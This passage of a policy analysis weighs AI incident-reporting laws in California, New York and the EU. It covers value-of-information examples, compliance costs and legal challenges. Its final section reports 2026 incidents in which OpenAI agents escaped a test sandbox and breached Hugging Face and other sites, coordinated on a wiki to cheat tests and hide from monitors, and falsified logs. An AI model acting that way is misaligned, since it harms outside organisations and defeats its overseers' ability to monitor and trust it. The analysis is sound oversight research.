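The report's value also depends on how likely legislators thought danger was at the start. At 50 percent, they would regulate without a report, and the report would be worth 12 because it would sometimes save them the cost of unnecessary rules. At 80 percent, the report is worth nothing, because even without a flag the chance of danger would still be about 47 percent, which is high enough to justify strict rules. It is also worth nothing at 5 percent, because a flag would raise the chance only to about 30 percent. In this example,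 the report can change a decision only for people who start between about 8 and 75 percent.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss without the mandate | Expected loss with it | Value of information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Reports flag 20% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones | 30 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| Legislators act on half the flags | 30 | 24.2 | 5.8 |
| Half the harm occurs before rules take effect | 30 | 30 | 0 |
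| Other sources already flag half the dangerous cases | 23.8 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| The chance of danger is 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Several of these problems could occur together. If the reports are narrow and legislators act on only half the flags, the information is worth about 1.7, and the mandate would have to cost less than about 4 percent of what strict rules would cost.

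High risk combined with delay is worse, because waiting can then do more harm than regulating immediately. Suppose the chance of danger is 50 percent and half the harm would occur while the legislature waited for the reports. It would lose 40 by regulating immediately, compared with an expected loss of 48 if it waited and then acted on flags. The legislature should not wait in this case, but the reports still contain useful information. It could require them alongside strict rules and use them to decide whether to keep the rules. The EU's approach is close to this.

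These calculations help explain why supporters of regulation disagree about SB 53. Those who think serious danger is fairly unlikely and would develop slowly have good reason to collect reports first, while those who think it is likely and could arrive before a second law takes effect have good reason to see the same policy as lost time.

### When a staged decision is an option

Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that spending money in stages is not enough to create an option, though managers often describe a small first investment as an option on a larger one. Tewari condenses their argument into three conditions. The investor must have a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a meaningful decision still to make.

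A legislature usually has the legal power to pass safety rules whether or not it has a reporting law. A reporting mandate can make that power more valuable by showing when to use it, but it does not preserve it. While the reports come in, a higher level of government might take the power away, or AI might become so important to the economy that strict rules become politically impossible.

A legislature's losses are harder to limit than an investor's. An investor who abandons a project loses only what it has cost so far. Adner and Levinthal stress that this protection comes from being able to stop, not from splitting a large payment into smaller ones. A legislature can limit a mandate's cost by repealing it, but repeal cannot undo harm that occurred while the legislature was waiting. In the worked example, calling the mandate a "cheap option" accounts for the 2 units it might cost but not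 the 50 units of harm that a dangerous technology might cause before any rules took effect.

Adner and Levinthal find the most trouble with the later decision. The holder of a financial option can look up the market price and has to decide by a fixed date, but a manager running a research project usually has no market price or deadline. A failed experiment shows only that one approach did not work in the time available, so the project's supporters can always ask to try another. A manager's career may also depend on a project that senior executives see as one of many. Employees at one technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that the firm had recognised it should end but kept reprieving.

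Something similar could happen with AI reports. Supporters and opponents of strict rules could both ask for another year of data, because a year without serious incidents would not prove the technology safe and a serious incident might be an isolated mistake. The yearly recommendations under California's act do not force a decision, so there is no equivalent of an expiry date.

As a remedy, Adner and Levinthal suggest setting deadlines and criteria for stopping before the first investment. For AI, this would mean agreeing in advance what evidence would lead to stricter rules and when legislators would review it. They acknowledge that an organisation with rigid criteria may fail to use unexpected discoveries. This drawback could be serious for AI, because the most informative incidents may be of a kind that nobody thought to list.

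They also propose judging whether a firm really uses options by how it ends projects, because many firms increase their spending in stages for other reasons. Firms that follow the theory should abandon projects earlier and more often. For a legislature, the equivalent test would be whether its later decisions depended on what the reports contained. A decision against new rules would count as using the option if the reports had given legislators good reason to think the rules were unnecessary.

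### Learning while the technology grows

The worked example treats the amount of harm as fixed, but developers keep building larger models while a legislature gathers reports. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should act when a technology's scale affects both how dangerous it is and how much people learn about it.

They distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. In learning by doing, people discover a technology's effects by developing or deploying it on a larger scale. They risk scaling up something dangerous that they cannot reverse. In learning by waiting, the scale stays the same and people learn as time passes, for instance because a side effect takes years to appear. The drawback is that they also have to wait for the benefits.

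In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful. In each period a company decides how far to scale it up, and it can never scale it back. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It also takes more risk than society would want, because it does not bear all the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, limits or both. It wants the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much the company's interests differ from society's.

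Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" achieves this. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. As the regulator learns more, it adjusts the limit for later periods. The company pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit.

The proof relies on the case where the company goes more slowly than the limit allows. It may do so because it has private evidence of danger and wants to be able to stop later. Since the company worries less about harm than society does, evidence that makes the company cautious is also a good reason for society to be cautious, so the regulator can leave that choice to the company. A company with private evidence that the technology is safe still has to obey the limit, and society may lose some benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when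 the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that offers the best guarantee and that the regulator would still have reason to follow later.

They do not analyse a policy that only gathers information, but their model has some implications for one. In the model, the regulator's information protects the public by changing the limit. Without a limit or a tax, the company chooses its own speed, and giving the regulator better information does not slow it down. The regulator keeps learning, but much of what it learns comes from the company scaling up, which is the riskier way to find out. Real reporting laws may do a little better, because a company that has to publish its risk assessments might act more carefully to protect its reputation, and the state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks.

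The model also weakens the argument that a government must know what companies know before it can restrict them, because the guarantee holds even when the company is much better informed than the regulator. Reports would still help the regulator set a better limit, but they would do the most good if a limit already existed.

None of this shows that governments should restrict the growth of AI now. A regulator optimistic about the technology might set a limit so high that no company ever reached it. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure the scale of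 a technology and enforce the limit, which would both be difficult in practice.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much evidence might be worth once a binding rule exists. In its model, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of permanently losing human control over AI, but also to limit how far the rule delays AI development, so that a rival does not take the lead. Whether it can do both depends on how effectively safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The scenario's numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not statistical estimates.

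If safety research might be only half as productive as the scenario's central value, no rule can guarantee both goals. If evidence shows that productivity is at least 69 percent of the central value, the regulator can guarantee both, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If evidence shows that productivity is at least the central value, the loss falls to 4.1 percent. In both cases, the chance of catastrophe is about 8 percent at the lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, compared with 75 percent with no rule. Better evidence therefore preserves about 9 percent of the value of five years of services, because it lets the regulator meet the same limits with a less burdensome rule.

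Gan's scenario also offers some support for learning before choosing a rule. One proposal would require AI companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research, which would slow the development of new models. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer with no better protection. A regulator would need to know how well safety research works to avoid that mistake. The state laws do not directly require companies to report this. The reports they do require might show that a safeguard had failed, but would rarely show how much a year of safety research had reduced the danger.

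## Are these mandates cheap, and can they be undone?

In the worked example, a reporting mandate was worth having if it cost less than 29 percent as much as strict rules. If the reports were narrow and legislators acted on only half the warnings, the limit fell to about 4 percent. The California Legislature's fiscal analyses of SB 53 estimate the law's cost to the state but not to developers, so the best available figures for companies come from similar proposals.

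### Compliance costs

Under President Biden, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made developers of advanced AI models report to it every three months. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, notes that the department expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one person's time. Three industry groups told the department that the estimate was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments business suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

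In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several AI models to estimate the work required by New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. They are weak evidence because they are guesses based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which included audits and a ban on unreasonably risky models that the final act left out. Official estimates are not very reliable either. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

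Even so, the errors would have to be enormous to make these laws expensive. If a developer needs 2,810 hours of work at $395 an hour, the highest rate Rinehart cites, it pays about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If that estimate is ten times too low, the cost is about 2 percent of that company's revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. SB 53's sponsors point out, in a letter reproduced in the Senate's floor analysis, that these companies spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars training their most advanced models. Even under the 4 percent limit, a mandate costing $1.1 million would be worthwhile if strict rules cost the company more than about $28 million, and having to withhold a single frontier model would probably cost more than that.

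The European rules demand more work. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimates that the heaviest requirements then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. At the top of that range, compliance for a $500 million model would cost $6.7 million. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer low figures, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative. It also made the estimate more than a year before the Code of Practice added detailed Model Reports and incident updates.

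SB 53's sponsors argued that its duties were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. The law lets a developer meet the transparency-report requirement with a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. This keeps compliance costs down, but much of the material would have been published anyway. For that material, the law's main benefit is that a company cannot quietly stop publishing when the results become embarrassing.

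Some investors say that disclosure rules are cheap only for big companies. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that a large company can hand the work to its lawyers, while a startup may have no lawyer on staff. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter rules. The argument is reasonable for disclosure laws in general but weak against SB 53. A startup that adapts another company's model is not a frontier developer unless it uses, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. If it reaches that level with less than $500 million in revenue, it has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short fact sheet with each model. Perault also proposes a short fact sheet, and SB 53 already requires two of the items on it, the release date and the supported languages.

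### The cost of reading the reports

The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give the California Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, eight positions and $2.2 million. Cal OES, the emergency office that receives the reports, would get two positions and $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). With money for the Department of Technology, the total is a little over $3 million.

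How the money is divided seems to reflect the bill's history. An earlier version would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee recorded that the Department of Justice wanted eight staff and about $2 million a year to review them and enforce the act. Late amendments moved the reports to Cal OES, but the department's request hardly changed. As a result, Cal OES, which has more than 1,900 positions, would get two new people to read about deceptive models and internal risk assessments.

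Cal OES has some relevant experience because it oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, but its record on another technical project is less encouraging. It expected to finish a new emergency-call system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has since spent $456.6 million, and completion has slipped to 2030. The budget committee's staff wrote that earlier updates from Cal OES "did not mention or understated significant challenges". Running a telephone network is very different from reviewing AI incidents, but the Legislature depends on Cal OES for a candid account of both.

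Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that disclosure works only if agencies have enough technical expertise to know what to ask for and check the answers. Two of them, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later worked on the study that led to SB 53. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) raises the same concern about another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Enforcing that law would take considerable resources, and state governments have little expertise in AI.

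Large developers will pay for New York's planned office, so it could hire more people without competing with schools and roads for tax revenue.

The European Union is spending much more on staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that the office has more than 140 staff and that most of those in the safety unit have technical backgrounds. By August 2026, the two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more posts for 2027, though budget negotiations could delay or cancel them.

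Even that may not be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has well over 100 other responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

California's mandate looks cheaper than the EU's because the state spends little on it, but this may be a false economy. In the worked example, the information lost half its value when legislators acted on only half the warnings. It would lose as much if an overstretched office failed to recognise half of them. A few more technical staff would cost very little compared with what companies spend on one model.

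### Costs outside the compliance budget

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to keep its promises vague, which would make the framework less useful to everyone else. If a company promised that outside experts would test whether each of its models could help with biological weapons, and then skipped the tests, the Attorney General could easily show a breach. The Attorney General would struggle to do so if the company had only promised to "consider" outside testing. The good-faith exemption, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, does not appear to excuse a company that breaks its own framework.

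A company might also do less testing, because it has to send Cal OES summaries only of the internal-use assessments it makes. Its framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, which limits how much testing it can cut. But it may still hesitate to order an extra study whose results it would have to share.

Security is another concern, because a detailed description of a company's safeguards could help someone get around them. Redactions and the exemption from public-records requests reduce this risk, and California also requires Cal OES to limit access to staff who need it. But from January 2027 three states will hold similar documents, and the EU's AI Office will hold longer ones. Each additional copy increases the risk of theft. The reports most useful to a regulator are often the ones that would do the most damage if they leaked.

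Developers will also have to report some incidents several times. Because the three states share a definition, a company can send each one much the same report, but in practice it will have to meet the shorter deadline in New York and Illinois. The European report will take more effort.

### California's federal-equivalence clause

SB 53 includes a way to reduce this duplication. Under the text on Counsel Stack, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to meet the state's reporting requirement by following the federal standard. A developer that makes this choice and falls short of the federal standard breaks California law, so the state could penalise it for failing to follow federal guidance that is not itself binding.

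The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports. It also does not require the federal system to send anything to California. If a company reported only to the federal government, its incidents might never appear in the yearly summary for the Legislature, which covers the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. Companies would save some paperwork, but California could lose much of the evidence it passed the law to obtain. Cal OES does not have to designate a federal standard, or it could wait for one that provides for sharing reports with the states.

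### The First Amendment objection

The US Constitution limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Perault argues that many AI disclosure mandates would be unconstitutional for this reason. Courts are most willing to uphold a requirement to disclose commercial information if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement is not too burdensome. Other compelled speech must pass a stricter test.

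Perault relies on two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. It held that the state could not make businesses "opine on and mitigate" that risk, and it blocked this part of the law before trial. It also held that the First Amendment applies even when the required information goes only to the government. California therefore cannot defend SB 53's confidential summaries simply by pointing out that the public will never see them.

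*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies post their terms of service and report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. The court blocked it because the reports would have forced companies to express views on politically contentious subjects, which went further than telling customers the terms of a transaction. It also thought the law demanded more than consumers needed to make informed decisions. Perault says that predictions about the future dangers of AI are just as subjective and hotly debated.

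California could reply that reporting what happened is different from being forced to give an opinion. This argument is strongest for incident reports, because California's form mostly requires plain facts. The form also requires an explanation of why the event qualifies, but that is a narrow judgment about how a legal definition applies.

The argument is harder to make for safety frameworks. California could argue that a framework is a factual account of what a company does, and that a company can describe its precautions without agreeing that a catastrophe is likely. But the social media companies in *X Corp.* were also describing their own practices, and the court still found that the law made them express views. How a company protects its model weights from theft is a less political subject than which posts it removes, but people disagree fiercely in public about whether AI could cause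 a catastrophe.

Summaries of risk assessments look the most vulnerable, because they closely resemble the reports in *NetChoice*. The best defence is that SB 53 asks developers to summarise assessments they carry out under their own frameworks and by methods they choose. An opponent would answer that the law also requires developers to have a framework, so a company cannot easily avoid forming an opinion on the subject.

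A court could therefore strike down the provisions that require companies to disclose how they judge danger and leave incident reporting in place. California would then depend on reports that omit most near misses. Such a ruling would be worse for the state than repeal, because the Legislature could not simply pass the same provisions again if it later wanted the information.

### What repeal would undo

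A legislature can repeal a reporting law by an ordinary vote, and developers could then stop filing and publishing. But nobody can recall a published framework once others have copied it. If it contained a detail that helps attackers, the harm would continue after repeal. Legislators would also keep whatever they had learned, which is the purpose of these laws.

Some of the staff would stay too. California's proposed budget describes most of its SB 53 funding as ongoing, and agencies rarely choose to close their own programmes. Companies will have hired compliance staff and may come to prefer rules they already know how to follow.

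Repeal in one state would also leave the others' laws in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had complained that the first RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the state copied California's law to fix this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Shared definitions save companies work, but they mean that a mistake in California's wording is now law in three states. If California amended its law to require developers to report every theft of model weights, New York and Illinois would each have to amend theirs separately.

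SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The Legislature could restore that power, but until it does, the state cannot learn from local experiments.

These lasting effects are small compared with the unrecoverable costs of a strict safety rule. A reporting law that ends leaves behind mostly old documents, a few public employees and a set of definitions. The main exception is leaked security information.

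### Expiry and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Assembly committee's detailed summary of SB 53 does not list one, though an earlier version of the bill would have dissolved a group planning a public computing centre once it had delivered its report.

California relies on yearly advice instead, and its Department of Technology must deliver the first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department requested one permanent manager and $360,000 in one-time funding for temporary staff and consultants, according to an April agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026). The department said it would miss the deadline without this money, and the committee's staff recommended approving it.

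The department must advise on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The act does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines what developers have to report. This is a significant gap in the review, because that definition is the part of the law most likely to leave useful evidence unreported. The department could still comment on it in its wider account of AI safety.

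The yearly reports in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of the law, but they start later. In the EU, the Code is reviewed regularly, and the Commission can revise the AI Act's computing threshold without new legislation. Article 112 of the Act also requires it to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

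## Did the reporting rules bring the first serious incidents to light?

The reporting rules mostly did not bring the first serious incidents to light. Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into or misused the computer systems of organisations that had no part in training or testing them. California's reporting duties had applied since January 2026 and the EU's since August 2025, but the public learned about these incidents from victims, outside researchers, journalists and developers that disclosed them voluntarily. OpenAI did report the most serious one to the European Commission, but there is no public sign that any developer reported one under California's law.

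### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers, and it kept them in a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out by themselves.

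OpenAI released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a commercial product on 9 July, while the incident was under way, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI had some warning of the attack. According to Mission Local, the company later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. A California official told legislators that OpenAI had seen similar misbehaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time.

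Between 9 and 13 July, the agents took about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also could not identify the underlying model, although it had reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions.

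OpenAI announced on 21 July that the previously unnamed models behind the Hugging Face breach were its own. A week later, the OECD's public database of AI incidents listed four other platforms that the models had breached (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, 2026).

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for similar events and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. An outside company that ran the tests had left internet access open by mistake, so Claude had not escaped from anything. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organisations had names similar to those of the made-up targets in the tests. Meta also disclosed an incident at about the same time.

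OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack, and that some had falsified parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and that the review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University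 of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access and have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Why California's law did not require a report

On 10 August, two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the recent incidents had come to light through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation". Cal OES is the emergency office that receives reports under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the reporting portal had received anything. He gave no number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

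Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is reasonable in general, because AI companies face ordinary hacking attempts all the time and a small office could not usefully read about each one. But the Hugging Face breach was unusual, as Snow had stressed in his testimony. No human carried out the attack, and it harmed a business that knew nothing about the test. SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

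Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the four categories of critical safety incident. They concluded that three did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful.

The breach does not fit the category for model weights because the agents broke into another company's systems. No public information suggests that anyone took OpenAI's weights or that the breach hurt anyone.

The catastrophic-risk category covers only incidents that have already caused mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The cost to Hugging Face was far below that.

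Loss of control seems the closest match, because the agents escaped from where OpenAI had confined them and did things it had not asked for. But this category also requires death or bodily injury, so a developer can completely lose control of a model without having to tell the state.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been hurt. One of its three conditions is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The falsified logs that METR and Redwood described a month later make the deception condition easier to meet.

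The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that this requirement excluded the breach because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation. That reading seems too broad. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

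The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the incident demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Someone arguing for a report could say that the agents had carried out an autonomous cyberattack, which the law lists as a route to catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the damage was small and far from mass casualties, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. The developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met, and often cannot judge well without the kind of investigation that a report might prompt.

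Snow answered before OpenAI had finished investigating the incident and before the outside researchers had published their findings. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the same hearing, said he could not yet classify the incident legally because the company's investigation was continuing. Snow and Bauer-Kahan discussed the thresholds for injuries, money and computing power, but neither mentioned deception. The California State Assembly background paper also left it out, describing reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators may not have realised that the law had a deception category that might apply.

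Another obstacle is that SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model above its computing threshold. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no public information shows whether OpenAI's research model passed that threshold. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, told the committees that one of the models involved in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold was still set at the right level.

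The state might have learned very little even from a mandatory report, because California's form calls for little more than a short description of the event. Arnold and Llerena list details they would have wanted that the form does not call for, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, and how soon it told the companies affected. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the post-mortem OpenAI had promised to publish would probably be more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

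Cal OES might have learned something from OpenAI's summaries of internal-use risk, since the agents were in internal use when they escaped. But those summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they contained any warning.

There was also some doubt that the system was working at all. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Snow testified that after the incidents, the state's cybersecurity centre had briefed developers on what they had to report and was drawing up procedures for responding to extreme cases. By then the law had been in force for seven months.

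### Earlier incidents that came out later

Three other incidents involving OpenAI's agents began before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's part in them until September.

The first incident involved RubyGems, a website that distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May the site suspended new registrations for four days, and it removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). Its maintainers could see what looked like malicious activity. Independent researchers connected the activity to OpenAI four months later (Kovacs, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, 2026).

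OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they had done so for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Institute for Law & AI gives a more serious account, saying the agents flooded the site with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

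In the spring, OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language website about programming that anyone could edit. For about two months they used it as a message board, trading tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and hide what they were doing from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced more than 15,000 edits to the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Reuters published the story in early September, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover employees who go to the press.

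In the third incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The order of these events matters for the option argument because the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of the four and the last to happen, was the first that the public could connect to OpenAI. If governments had received reports on RubyGems in May or the Medicare portal in June, they would have had several weeks' notice that OpenAI's agents were interfering with other people's systems. They might not have acted on it, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to stop a test. But a reporting law is supposed to provide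 this kind of early evidence.

The argument depends on OpenAI having known about the incidents at the time, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The evidence that it knew about the wiki incident is fairly good. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took to mean that employees had found out and shut the agents down. It is less clear when OpenAI learned of its agents' connection to RubyGems.

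With no reporting law to rely on, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of any similar cases. Nolan reports that Ryan said the company refused to answer.

### What OpenAI had to tell the EU

The European rules did better, though not consistently. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Commission's AI Office. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems. The company has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

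News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when. Nolan's account agrees. Eleven days after Nolan, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both versions seem to be based on the same remarks by Regnier, who said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot read them to check which version is correct.

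The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is part of the difficulty. The EU drafted the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose and added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Under the Act, a model is a component that someone builds into a system for a particular use. Article 55 requires model providers to report serious incidents, but the definition still refers only to harm that an AI system causes.

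The definition also fits the Hugging Face breach badly. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. Nobody died or fell ill, and there is no public evidence of a serious violation of fundamental rights. That leaves "serious harm to property", but the Institute for Law & AI explains that, for AI systems, property seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any. On a literal reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach.

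The Commission reads the duty more widely. Its guidelines on general-purpose models also count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the guidelines apparently cover breaches caused by a model as well as attacks on one. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also calls for a report when a model's involvement leads "directly or indirectly" to a serious breach.

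Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and a company could argue that the Commission has stretched the Act beyond its wording. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court should accept the wider reading, because incident reports are meant to inform regulators about risks that only the companies can see. In practice, only the Commission enforces these rules, so a company that relies on the literal definition takes a considerable risk. Neither document makes clear how bad a breach must be to count as "serious".

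It is also unclear whether the rules cover models that were never put on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is uncertain how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters argued that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules for this reason.

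The Institute for Law & AI reaches a different conclusion because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. OpenAI had released that model a few days before the agents got into Hugging Face, and indirect involvement is enough to trigger the duty to report. Once one marketed model brings an incident within the rules, the report has to cover every model that played a significant part. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, so the EU's coverage of its first major case may have depended on the timing of the release.

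This gap will matter more if developers keep more of their most capable models for internal use.

OpenAI may have had several reasons for not reporting the RubyGems incident. If its agents did only harmless things there, the incident was not serious under any definition, but the removal of more than 500 malicious files makes that explanation harder to accept. OpenAI may also have interpreted an unclear duty narrowly, as Euractiv suggests.

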